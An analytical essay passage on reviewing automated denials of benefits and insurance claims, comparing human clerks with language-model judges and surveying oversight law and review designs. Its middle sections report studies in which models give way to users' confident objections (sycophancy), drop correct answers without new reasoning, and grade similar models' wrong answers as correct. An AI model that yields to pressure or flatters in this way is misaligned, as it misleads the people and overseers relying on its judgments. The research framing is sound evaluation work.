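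### Following precedent isn't the same as being right

The experiment measures which facts changed the outcome. It has no correct answer to compare decisions against, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o decided the appeal correctly. A reviewer can follow precedent every time and still be wrong, because the precedent may be bad or may not fit the facts. Spamann and Klöhn used a weak precedent, so a judge who departed from it hadn't necessarily made a mistake.

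Suppose an office's earlier decisions wrongly count student loans as income. A model that follows those decisions will uphold every denial that repeats the error, and its record will look good because it is consistent. A clerk might correctly reverse one of those denials for a bad reason, such as feeling sorry for the student.

An automated reviewer also can't correct a wrong fact by following a rule. If the first system read a blank income field as zero and the reviewing model receives only that figure, the model will apply the income limit correctly to the wrong number.

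Posner and Saran think the judges' willingness to depart from strict rules is a strength. In an April 2026 lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner compared AI models to law students and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" But this willingness is a strength only if judges depart from the rules in the right cases. The war crimes experiment gives little reason to think they do, because the researchers chose characteristics of the defendant that were legally irrelevant. Many of the bail judges who overrode their algorithm also reacted to facts that predicted very little.

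Posner also warned that when an AI model explains a decision, "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions". The warning is fair, but it also applies to people. In the war crimes case, the judges discussed precedent and policy in their written reasons and never mentioned the defendant's character, which had affected their decisions far more than either.

### A car accident with a right answer

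Posner and Saran's later paper, *Silicon Formalism*, more plausibly measures accuracy. It repeats an experiment from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022). In that experiment, 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied in a car accident case.

A French article, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, explains how the researchers scored the answers. In Wyoming, courts follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a looser standard, which the researchers took to require the law of the state where both parties lived. The Czech magazine Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* gives the share of decisions that followed the law:

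- GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro: 100%
- Gemini 2.5 Pro: 92%
- o4-mini: 79%
- Llama 4 Maverick: 75%
- Federal judges: 52%
- GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout: 50%

The gap between the best and worst models is as wide as the gap between the best models and the judges, so asking whether "AI" beats people at this task makes little sense without naming the model. A model could also score 50% without guessing. If the cases were split evenly between the two states, a model that always applied the law of the accident's location would be right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota.

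Posner and Saran defend the judges by arguing that a standard leaves them some freedom, which they may use to avoid an unjust result. That can't be the whole explanation, because Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that judges followed the law more closely under the fixed rule, where they had no such freedom. They also found no evidence that sympathy for either side influenced the judges.

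An income limit for a benefit is much more like Wyoming's rule than South Dakota's standard, so a good model should have an advantage in applying it. But in an experiment, every fact in the file is already settled. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out that such experiments simplify the information real judges work with. They review tools that predict reoffending, and find mixed results in studies that compare these tools with people. Judges can use facts that the tool never receives, but irrelevant details and tiredness also affect their decisions.

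### The same question in different words

Models don't get tired, but a change of wording can affect their answers. In *Not ready for the bench*, Purushothama (2025) tested how models interpret legal language and found that changing the question format could lead a model to a very different conclusion. The models' answers also correlated only weakly to moderately with people's.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) is more favourable to the models. It reanalyses figures from the scholar Choi, who gave GPT-4.1 2,000 rephrasings of legal questions. Rephrasing changed the model's verdict at most 3% of the time in two of the five scenarios, and 2–9% of the time in a third. In the other two, the verdict changed 28–52% and 31–47% of the time, close to a coin toss. All five scenarios came from unusually contested litigation, so routine requests may produce steadier answers.

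People disagreed with one another on these questions. The typical person's answer was 21–23 percentage points from the average human answer, and the figures for three models were about 20 to 24 points. By this measure, one of these models was about as good a guide to the average view as one person chosen at random.

The models also disagreed with each other much less than people did. This doesn't show that they were right, because they may not have reached their answers independently and may have made the same mistakes.

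### An earlier score pulls the next one down

An earlier decision can influence models even though they don't fear blame. Psychologists call this kind of influence anchoring. In the classic demonstration, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who saw 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw 65 guessed 45%.

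*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested whether seeing a previous score changes how eight models score a text. Each model scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, it saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another, it also saw a note that described the text as a revision and gave a previous score. The researchers had picked that score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text. The table shows how the note changed the results.

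| Model | Change in average score | Change in share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 points |

The changes in pass rate for the last two models could be due to chance, as could the change in score for Llama 3.1 8B. The two models with the largest drops in score were commercial ones, so being larger or more expensive did not prevent a drop. Scores also fell on questions with factual answers, by an average of 0.34 points, compared with 0.05 for reviews of computer code.

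In the models the researchers examined more closely, the exact value of the previous score made comparatively little difference. The note seems to have worked more as a flag that the text had failed before than as a number to adjust from. A denied request sent for review carries the same sort of flag.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested a sorting task from industry, where people had labelled the right answers. Telling the model about an earlier verdict blocked 48% of error corrections and changed 10.18% of correct judgments to the wrong label it had been given. If the 48% rate applied to denials, a model that would otherwise correct 350 of the invented office's 500 wrong denials would correct only 182 when told that the first system had denied the requests.

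Telling the model to ignore the earlier score did not reduce that score's effect on the model's own scores, and neither did asking the model to reason step by step. The instruction to ignore it did improve accuracy somewhat in the industry task.

It's hard to say whether people would have resisted the random scores better than the models did. The Greek teachers left about half of an earlier marker's harsh mistake in place, and the models seem to have been swayed less. If the texts deserved about 4, the random scores were about 2 points too low on average, so GPT-4.1 moved roughly a fifth of the way towards them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about a third. But the tasks were quite different, and the teachers may not have been reacting to the earlier mark alone.

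Giving weight to an earlier verdict isn't always a mistake, either. The random scores were worthless, though the models had no way to detect this, whereas most of the invented office's denials are right. But the office is wrong to count the reviewer's agreement as a second opinion when part of that agreement only repeats the first.

### Giving way when someone objects

An applicant who appeals claims that the decision was wrong. A model reviewing appeals will approve invalid requests if it accepts such claims too easily, but appeals are pointless if it never accepts them.

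The usual measure is the flip rate, the share of answers that a model changes after someone objects. It counts good and bad changes together. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separates them into regressive flips, from a right answer to a wrong one, and progressive flips, from a wrong answer to a right one. If 100 people appeal and 60 of their denials are wrong, a model that reverses every denial without checking any of them has a flip rate of 100%. It corrects all 60 mistakes, which are progressive flips, but also reverses 40 correct denials, which are regressive flips.

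Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 tests on 11 recent models. In the main series, a model judged whether someone in a short story had acted wrongly or acceptably. A user then sent a one-line reply, and the model answered again. They repeated the same conversation without the reply to measure its effect. The figures below are the increase, in percentage points, in the share of answers each model changed when the reply was included.

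| Model | User confidently states the opposite view | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The ranking of these four models depends almost entirely on how the user objects. An office that tested them only with mild objections would choose Claude Sonnet 5 as the hardest to sway, and might then find that it often gave way to applicants who sounded sure of themselves. Claude Opus 5 barely changed its answers under either kind of objection. The stories have no agreed right answer, so changed answers aren't necessarily errors.

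Objections had much more effect on close calls. Models were nearly 40 percentage points more likely to change their answers after an objection on stories where their answers had been split than on stories where they had always answered the same way. On the ten closest stories for Claude Sonnet 5, a confident opposing view changed its answer about 92 points more often. So in a borderline case, the outcome could depend on whether the applicant or the insurer spoke last.

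Pressure also shifted the models' answers towards "no" when they were asked for a plain yes or no. If the same happens in reviews of requests, the effect on the applicant could depend on how the question is worded. A shift towards "no" would hurt the applicant if the office asks "Should we approve this request?" but help if it asks "Was the denial correct?"

Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, which have right answers. Under pressure, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any new working. Placing a written calculation in the model's earlier answer could make it more likely to keep a wrong result as well as a right one. So a reviewer that has written out a plausible case for a wrong denial may be harder to persuade to reverse it than one that has only said "deny".

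Small models can change their answers even when the objection contains no argument. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports how often such objections changed a model's answer to multiple-choice questions that had passed the study's screening: 38.6% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B, 10.7% for Mistral 7B and 0.8% for Gemma 2 9B. These are older models that an office could run cheaply on its own computers, so it shouldn't assume that a cheap automated reviewer will keep its answer when someone objects.

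### Similar models miss the same mistakes

A model may also rate text too highly because the text comes from itself or from a similar model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used one model to grade the answers of others. Each grader overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company or family, mainly because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers itself.

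This can happen even if a model doesn't recognise or prefer its own style. Models may also have such a preference, and researchers could measure it by having someone else reword a model's wrong answers and checking whether the model still accepts them. Either cause has the same result for an applicant. If the insurer buys its denial software and its reviewer from the same company, the reviewer may accept the wrong denials that most need correcting.

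Graders also understated the accuracy of models better than themselves, because they marked some correct answers as wrong. An office that uses a weaker model to check a stronger one could therefore overturn correct decisions.

An automated reviewer bought from a different supplier may still repeat the original system's mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of model on tasks where each had to apply written criteria. The language models repeated most of the mistakes that the other model had made with the greatest confidence. The criteria may have pointed clearly to the wrong answer, so that every system that read them closely made the same mistake. A clerk might also make that mistake if she relied only on the criteria, but she could also know how the office applies them in practice.

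### Ten reviewers with the information of three and a half

An office might try to compensate for one model's mistakes by taking a majority vote of several models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two of their ten model judges, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means identical errors. Together, the ten judges gave about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent judges.

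A standard formula gives the same result. If n reviewers have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent reviewers. With n = 10 and r = 0.21, that is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. Adding more reviewers of the same kind hardly helps, since 100 of them would be worth only about 4.6, and no number of them would be worth more than 4.8.

The judges' shared errors can also make a new system look better than it is. In up to 28% of the comparisons Hossain and colleagues ran, one system appeared significantly better than another only because the analysis treated the judges' errors as independent. A vendor could truthfully report that ten models preferred its new reviewer to the old one and still have fairly weak evidence that the new one is better.

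### Three hundred shared errors

A model that shares the first system's errors can catch fewer wrong denials than a person does. In the invented office, with its 500 wrong denials, a person who catches 30% of them finds 150, and a model that catches 70% finds 350. But if 300 of the wrong denials come from mistakes the model shares with the first system, it can catch only those among the other 200, and 70% of 200 is 140.

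The model therefore does slightly worse than the person, although it is more than twice as good at finding mistakes it doesn't share. It would do better than her only if it shared fewer than about 286 of the 500 mistakes. The next table shows what happens if the office adds another reviewer to check the denials the model upheld.

| Who reviews the denials | Wrong denials caught |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 150 |
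| Model alone, with 300 shared errors | 140 |
| Model, then a second model that shares the same 300 errors | 182 |
| Model, then a person | 248 |

The second model catches 70% of the 60 remaining mistakes within its reach, or 42. The person catches 30% of all 360 remaining mistakes, or 108. This assumes that she is as alert as before after two automated denials, which is doubtful given how people respond to automated advice. But even at half that rate, she would still find 54.

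A test with planted mistakes wouldn't reveal the problem. If the model finds 70% of the random errors the office inserts into old files, managers will expect it to catch 350 of the 500 wrong denials. It catches 140, or 28%, because the first system's mistakes aren't random. The office would have to test the model on the first system's real denials, after independently establishing the right answers. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share.

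The test should also include correct denials. If the model wrongly reverses 5% of the 1,500 correct denials, it creates 75 new mistakes, which reduces the net gain from its 140 corrections to 65.

These numbers are invented, and the measured correlation of 0.21 comes from models that graded text, not benefit claims. People may also make the same mistakes as the software, especially if both rely on the same blurred payslip. A model that checks a person's draft, like the unemployment-benefit software Martin and colleagues describe, may share fewer mistakes with the person who wrote it. Martin and colleagues give no error rates for such software, so the size of that advantage is unclear.

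### What a model lacks, and what its operator supplies

A model has no career to protect, so it doesn't have a clerk's reasons for being reluctant to override the system. But its operator, the company or agency that runs it, can make it equally reluctant by changing a setting. In the earlier example, fear of blame and paperwork raised a clerk's threshold for approving a request from 50% to 80%. If a model estimates the chance that each denied request is valid, its operator can set the same 80% threshold.

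Suppose the model gives 350 of the 500 wrongly denied requests more than a 50% chance of being valid, but only 120 of them more than 80%. Raising the threshold for overturning a denial from 50% to 80% would then leave another 230 wrong denials in place. An insurer that profits from denials could set a high threshold in the software instead of pressuring human reviewers through caseloads and scorecards. An inspector with access to the settings could see that threshold, but might not discover that a clerk defers out of fear, since she may not admit the fear even to herself.

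Written instructions can matter as much as thresholds. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 language models act as jurors in controversial criminal cases and collected 432,000 decisions. A juror's assigned political ideology strongly affected how severe its verdicts were. Defendants' emotional appeals could backfire because the models sometimes treated them as a sign of guilt or inconsistency.

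These results don't necessarily conflict with *Judge AI*, where no instruction made GPT-4o respond to sympathy. Giving a model a political identity is different from asking it to weigh a fact that the law excludes, and the models and cases also differed. An operator shouldn't assume that a model will stick to the law whatever its instructions. A benefits office that tells its model to act as a strict guardian of public money could get more denials without changing any rules.

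A model also doesn't slow down under a heavy caseload. Before the pandemic, US states paid 97% of new unemployment claims on time, according to Martin and colleagues, but the share fell below 60% when applications surged. A model could have reviewed the last file of the day as thoroughly as the first. But because a model can handle so many cases, a single fault can do a great deal of damage. In Michigan, an automated system falsely accused thousands of people on unemployment benefits of fraud, and some reported fines of up to $100,000.

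Martin and colleagues note that AI systems tend to get worse as conditions change, for example when new kinds of claims appear. Replacing the model also carries risks. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) concludes from 14,882 judgments that a new model can be stricter or more lenient than the old one, rank the same cases in a different order, or fail to distinguish cases that the old one could tell apart. Newer versions weren't predictably stricter or more lenient. A software update can change the standard for every applicant at once, whereas replacing a human reviewer affects only the cases that person handles.

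One practical advantage of models over people is that an office can test how far a model defers before it decides any real cases. The office can submit each file twice, once with the earlier denial and once without, and count how often the answer changes. It can also change only the applicant's tone or the order of the documents. A person would remember the file, so Spamann and Klöhn had to compare different groups of judges to learn what influenced them, and could describe judges only in general.

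## Which laws and designs could make review more than a signature?

An operator can make a model readier to overturn denials by changing a setting, but making a human reviewer readier to do so takes laws and working arrangements that affect whether she reads the file and what happens to her if she disagrees with the system. Most of the relevant laws require a person to take part in the decision, but few deal with the reviewer's pay, targets or fear of blame.

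### What European law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". Consent is one exception, but a person who has consented can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the result.

Read literally, Article 22 of the GDPR stops applying as soon as a person signs off on the decision. Green (2022) points out in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this gives organisations a reason to add a rubber stamp. Regulators have tried to prevent this. Guidance from the EU's data protection regulators, quoted by Green, requires oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office holds that a rubber stamp doesn't take a decision outside Article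 22. From several such documents, Green draws three conditions for meaningful review: the reviewer must have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the system works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on the system's answer.

In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 to some cases where a person makes the final decision. A bank had refused someone a loan after getting information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. On a narrower reading, SCHUFA had only calculated a score and the bank had made the decision, so the applicant might have had no protection under Article 22 against either company.

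That makes it important to measure how much a reviewer relies on the system. Her agreement rate is a poor measure, although some of the guidance Green surveyed treats very frequent agreement as a sign that decisions are really automated. A careful reviewer of a very accurate system would also agree with it nearly every time, and she could lower her rate by overriding it at random. A better test would hide the score in a random sample of files. Suppose a lender's staff refuse 95% of low-scoring applicants when they see the score. If they refuse 90% when they don't see it, the score has little influence. If they refuse only 40%, they rely on it heavily.

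Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and benefit eligibility, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, awareness may not achieve much. It would not help a clerk who signs out of fear, and Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to check the system.

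The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts the regulators' test into statute by defining a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. But the Act also permits most such decisions, provided that people can contest the result and have a human look at it, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. An organisation can therefore stop reviewing decisions before they are made and review them only after a complaint. Green objects to relying on such rights because many people lack the means or knowledge to use them, and the low appeal rates in US health insurance suggest he is right.

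In its guidance, the Dutch data protection authority treats human intervention as meaningful only if it really contributes to the decision, and it identifies time pressure as one thing that can prevent this.

### A clinician for every denial

US state laws on insurers' software mostly regulate who makes the denial. Digital Health Insights, citing KFF, counts nine states with laws on AI in coverage decisions as of April 2026. Becker's Payer Issues lists seven new laws in *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026). *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) identifies human oversight of denials as a theme of that year's legislation.

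California enacted SB 1120 on 28 September 2024 (DLA Piper, 2024). *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (California Legislature, 2024) bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a competent licensed clinician can make those decisions, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Anyone on the plan's staff can approve a request.

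The provisions for health plans don't address the reviewer's pay or targets. They set deadlines for the plan, usually five business days (72 hours for urgent requests), but no minimum time for the clinician's review. A doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds hasn't considered 50 medical histories. If she spends two minutes on each, the record wouldn't show whether she was careful.

The California provisions do affect incentives indirectly. A written denial sent to the treating doctor must include the name and direct phone number of the clinician responsible, so a clinician who wrongly denies a request may get an unpleasant call from that doctor. The cost of a proper review also protects patients with small claims, as it did at Cigna before PxDx, because reviewing a small claim can cost the insurer more than paying it. This protection lasts only as long as clinicians actually read the files.

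Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect after 30 June 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, using "independent medical judgment", and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. It has no provisions on the director's pay, targets or personal liability. The word "solely" also raises the same problem as in Article 22, because a director who glances at the file before accepting a recommendation can claim to have relied on both.

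An earlier Arizona House version of the bill would have made it unprofessional conduct for a clinician to deny a request without reviewing it. That would have given her a personal reason to open the file. But she could have avoided the risk by approving requests unread, and she would have faced the same threat to her career even if her employer had given her far too many files.

According to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*, Arizona also no longer requires a medical director to sign a written denial of prior authorization, though the insurer must keep an internal record of who was responsible.

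Other states have similar rules requiring a human reviewer. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* reports that Washington requires reviewers to evaluate each patient's history and circumstances. Iowa lets software do the first review but requires a qualified person to make any denial, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*. For Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026) recommends federal guidance confirming that a qualified person must authorise every denial that software proposes. KFF notes that the state laws generally don't apply to health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most workers with employer insurance.

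Some federal rules address reviewers' incentives. Medicaid managed care contracts can't let plans pay reviewers in ways that encourage denying medically necessary services, according to eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. Reinhart's *Health Care Reform*, a law firm's summary, describes a broader rule that bars health plans from basing hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely someone is to support denials. IFEBP, an organisation for people who run employee benefit plans, describes the same rule for disability benefits. These rules apply whether or not software proposes the denial.

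### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other texts that call for human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that such policies have two flaws.

One problem with requiring human review is that people can't do the job. Most judges and officials can already override their algorithms, but they tend to do it badly. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. People who see a risk score may give risk more weight in their decisions without noticing. Green also thinks the job itself makes little sense, because agencies buy software that predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

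The other flaw is that a reviewer makes a bad system look safe and takes the blame when it fails. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm's precision, but called the result a mere "second opinion" when critics objected. In Detroit, police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

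Green finds a contradiction in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case about risk scores in sentencing. The court let judges consult the scores as long as the scores didn't determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

The evidence that people can't review automated decisions effectively is strong for forecasts such as those used in bail decisions, where most judges would do better to follow the algorithm. It is weaker when reviewers can look up the facts, as hotline staff could in Allegheny County, a finding Green mentions only briefly.

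The argument about legitimacy depends less on experiments. Green argues that even a perfect reviewer would make a system seem legitimate when it violates people's rights no matter how accurate it is. This is a serious objection to police facial recognition but a much weaker one to software that adds up someone's income.

### Proving that review works

Green's alternative would first require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all. The agency would also need evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and that the algorithm improves their decisions. Without good evidence, the agency should assume that oversight doesn't work. Testing would start with members of the public in a laboratory, then move to the kind of staff the agency employs. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the agency could use the algorithm, and monitoring would continue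 afterwards.

A fairly small trial can test whether review reduces errors. In the invented office, 25% of denials are wrong before review. After the careful reviewer has finished, 17% of the cases have the wrong outcome, including correct denials that she wrongly reversed. Suppose that before launch, the office sends 400 randomly chosen denials through review, leaves another 400 unreviewed, and has experts establish the right answers for all 800. The trial would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that large. At half an hour a file, the experts would need 400 hours, which a national agency could provide more easily than a small town.

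Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion from US constitutional law in *Evaluation as Due Process*. They argue that agencies have a legal duty to evaluate these systems, with benchmarks to show whether a person or a machine is more likely to deprive someone of a benefit by mistake. To show that this is feasible, they cite the US tax agency's evaluation of its telephone help lines, which came to include machine assistance. Green would usually keep decisions with people when evidence for the software is missing, while Ho and colleagues would also measure the existing human process. Their approach seems fairer, since unaided staff also wrongly deny requests.

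Defenders of human oversight often reply to critics that removing the person also removes discretion and a route to correction. Green agrees, and says that letting algorithms run alone isn't the answer. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) want people involved in individual benefit decisions, with the time and support to overturn the system's answer. They acknowledge that little research exists on what oversight should look like in practice. They also claim that oversight improves outcomes, citing the article in which Green argues nearly the opposite.

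The case for keeping a route to correction is still good. The careful reviewer reverses 180 wrong denials before the applicants hear anything, while appeals alone might reveal only about 58. A person can also respond to facts that the form has no box for, such as homelessness, which the Polish questionnaire left out. But the careless reviewer only adds mistakes, so the reply supports keeping reviewers whose work has been tested, which is close to what Green wants.

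### How six designs change the reviewer's choice

Suppose an office wants its reviewers to overturn a denial whenever the request is more likely valid than not. In the earlier algebra, extra blame, paperwork and reputational cover raised one reviewer's threshold for overturning a denial to about 91%. The table uses the same numbers to show how some of the proposed remedies would affect her.

| Change | How sure she must be that a request is valid before overturning a denial |
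|---|---|
| None | 91% |
| Reasons required for accepting as well as overriding | 86% |
| No extra blame for good-faith overrides | 80% |
| Audits that add an expected cost of 2 to either kind of mistake | 69% |
| All three | 55% |

With these numbers, no single change brings her close to 50%. Three other designs mainly affect whether she examines the file at all: having her judge the request before she sees the output, planting known errors, and changing how she is paid.

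The studies of judges, child-protection staff, job-centre counsellors and insurers provide no field evidence for any of the six designs, because none of the studies applied a design to some reviewers and not to others. Laboratory experiments give some direct support to judging first, and the accountability experiments indirectly support audits and reasons.

### Reasons for accepting as well as overriding

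If staff have to explain only their overrides, as with some of IPIC's recommendations, agreeing takes less work than overriding. Requiring reasons for both removes that difference. This would help most where the extra paperwork is the only thing stopping a clerk from approving a request she knows is valid.

The main drawback of requiring reasons for every decision is the time it takes. At two minutes each, the careful reviewer would spend about 67 hours a year explaining all 2,000 decisions, compared with just under seven for her 200 overrides, and she would probably start pasting in stock phrases. The office could instead pick one file in ten at random before she decides, and require reasons for those files whatever she concludes. This would also take about seven hours and would not make either answer more work than the other, but the office would lose the explanations for most overrides,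 which might have revealed faults in the software.

A good form would ask for something she can find only in the file, such as the income on the latest payslip.

Some state laws make denying a request more work than approving it. Iowa law, for example, requires written denials to state the criteria behind them, according to RISE. The difference in work disappears if the software also writes the explanation.

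### Equal audits of approvals and denials

An audit that checks the same percentage of approvals and denials gives reviewers as much reason to fear a wrong denial as a wrong approval. Checking the same number of each can have a different effect. If the invented office checks 200 approvals and 200 denials, it covers 2.5% of its approvals and 10% of its denials. A wrong denial is then four times as likely to be found as a wrong approval, so staff may approve too many requests.

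If the office checks 4% of approvals and 4% of denials, it will review 320 approvals and 80 denials, and wrong approvals and wrong denials will be equally likely to be checked. But with only 80 denials, the office could estimate the error rate among denials only to within about 10 percentage points either way. To get a more precise estimate, it could check extra denials without recording who made them.

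At 20 minutes a file, 400 audits take about 133 hours. The auditors should decide each case before they see what the system and the reviewer concluded, or they may defer as well.

KFF reports that Texas can inspect the use of automated systems in coverage reviews at any time, and that California requires periodic checks of a tool's accuracy. Neither measure is the same as regularly sampling reviewers' approvals and denials.

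### Judging before seeing the output

A reviewer who has to record her own answer before seeing the system's can't copy it. Green considers this requirement promising and cites experiments in which it improved the decisions people made with algorithms. Agudo and colleagues' experiment on the timing of advice also supports it.

The design doesn't work if the reviewer can guess the software's decision, as she can when she receives only denials. The office would have to mix in approvals. Adding 2,000 of them would double her files and, at five minutes each, take another 167 hours a year, though she might catch some of the 100 or so wrong approvals among them.

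If a reviewer's supervisor can see when she changes her mind, she may stick to a wrong first answer, as some of Almog's freelancers seem to have done. An office could reduce this by using first answers for research but not in staff appraisals.

### Known errors in the queue

An office can add denials it knows are wrong to the queue and check which reviewers catch them. This makes signing without reading riskier. Ten planted errors would usually be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 36% of wrong denials from one who signs without reading, because the first has only about a 1% chance of missing all ten. If one file in 50 is planted, a reviewer would see ten in 500 files.

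Somebody has to prepare the planted files and remove them before an applicant gets a letter. The office should plant wrong approvals as well, or staff may learn that overturning is always the safe answer.

The office can also plant only the kinds of mistake it has thought of. Human reviewers, like automated ones, may catch these invented errors but miss the software's real ones. Denials that the office later found to be wrong would make better test files, although they leave out mistakes that nobody discovered.

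### Protection for good-faith overrides

An office could promise not to punish a mistaken override if the reviewer had recorded a reasonable basis for it at the time. The promise is easy to make, but it works only if staff believe it, and a single well-known punishment could end that belief. Supervisors could also make the promise pointless by reversing the overrides, as ICE supervisors increasingly did.

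With protection alone, the reviewer in the table stays at 80%, partly because she can still avoid blame for accepting a wrong denial. To make blame harder to avoid, the office would have to hold her responsible for accepting a denial that the file plainly contradicts.

This design would protect bad overrides along with good ones. To count as acting in good faith, a reviewer should therefore have to check the relevant evidence, not just mean well. An inspector can try to verify that the reviewer did so.

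### Pay that doesn't depend on the outcome

The federal rules against rewarding denials remove an obvious incentive to deny, but a reviewer with a fixed salary can still have a speed target. Suppose agreeing with the software takes one minute, overturning a denial takes ten, and she has to clear 200 files in an eight-hour day. She can overturn at most 31, even if 50 of the denials are wrong.

Paying by the file also pressures reviewers to rush. At $2 a file, a reviewer earns $120 an hour if she signs one every minute and $24 an hour if she spends five minutes on each. An hourly wage without a file target would remove that pressure, but the employer would have to pay for the extra time.

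A fixed wage also doesn't change what the employer gains from denials. In WISeR, for example, CMS pays the vendor a share of averted spending regardless of how the vendor pays its clinicians. Using outside reviewers is one way to avoid this problem, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2021) already provides for independent review organisations to decide external appeals. They could also check a random sample of denials that nobody had appealed. But an outside firm may still want the insurer's business, so it would be better for a regulator to choose the firm and assign the files.
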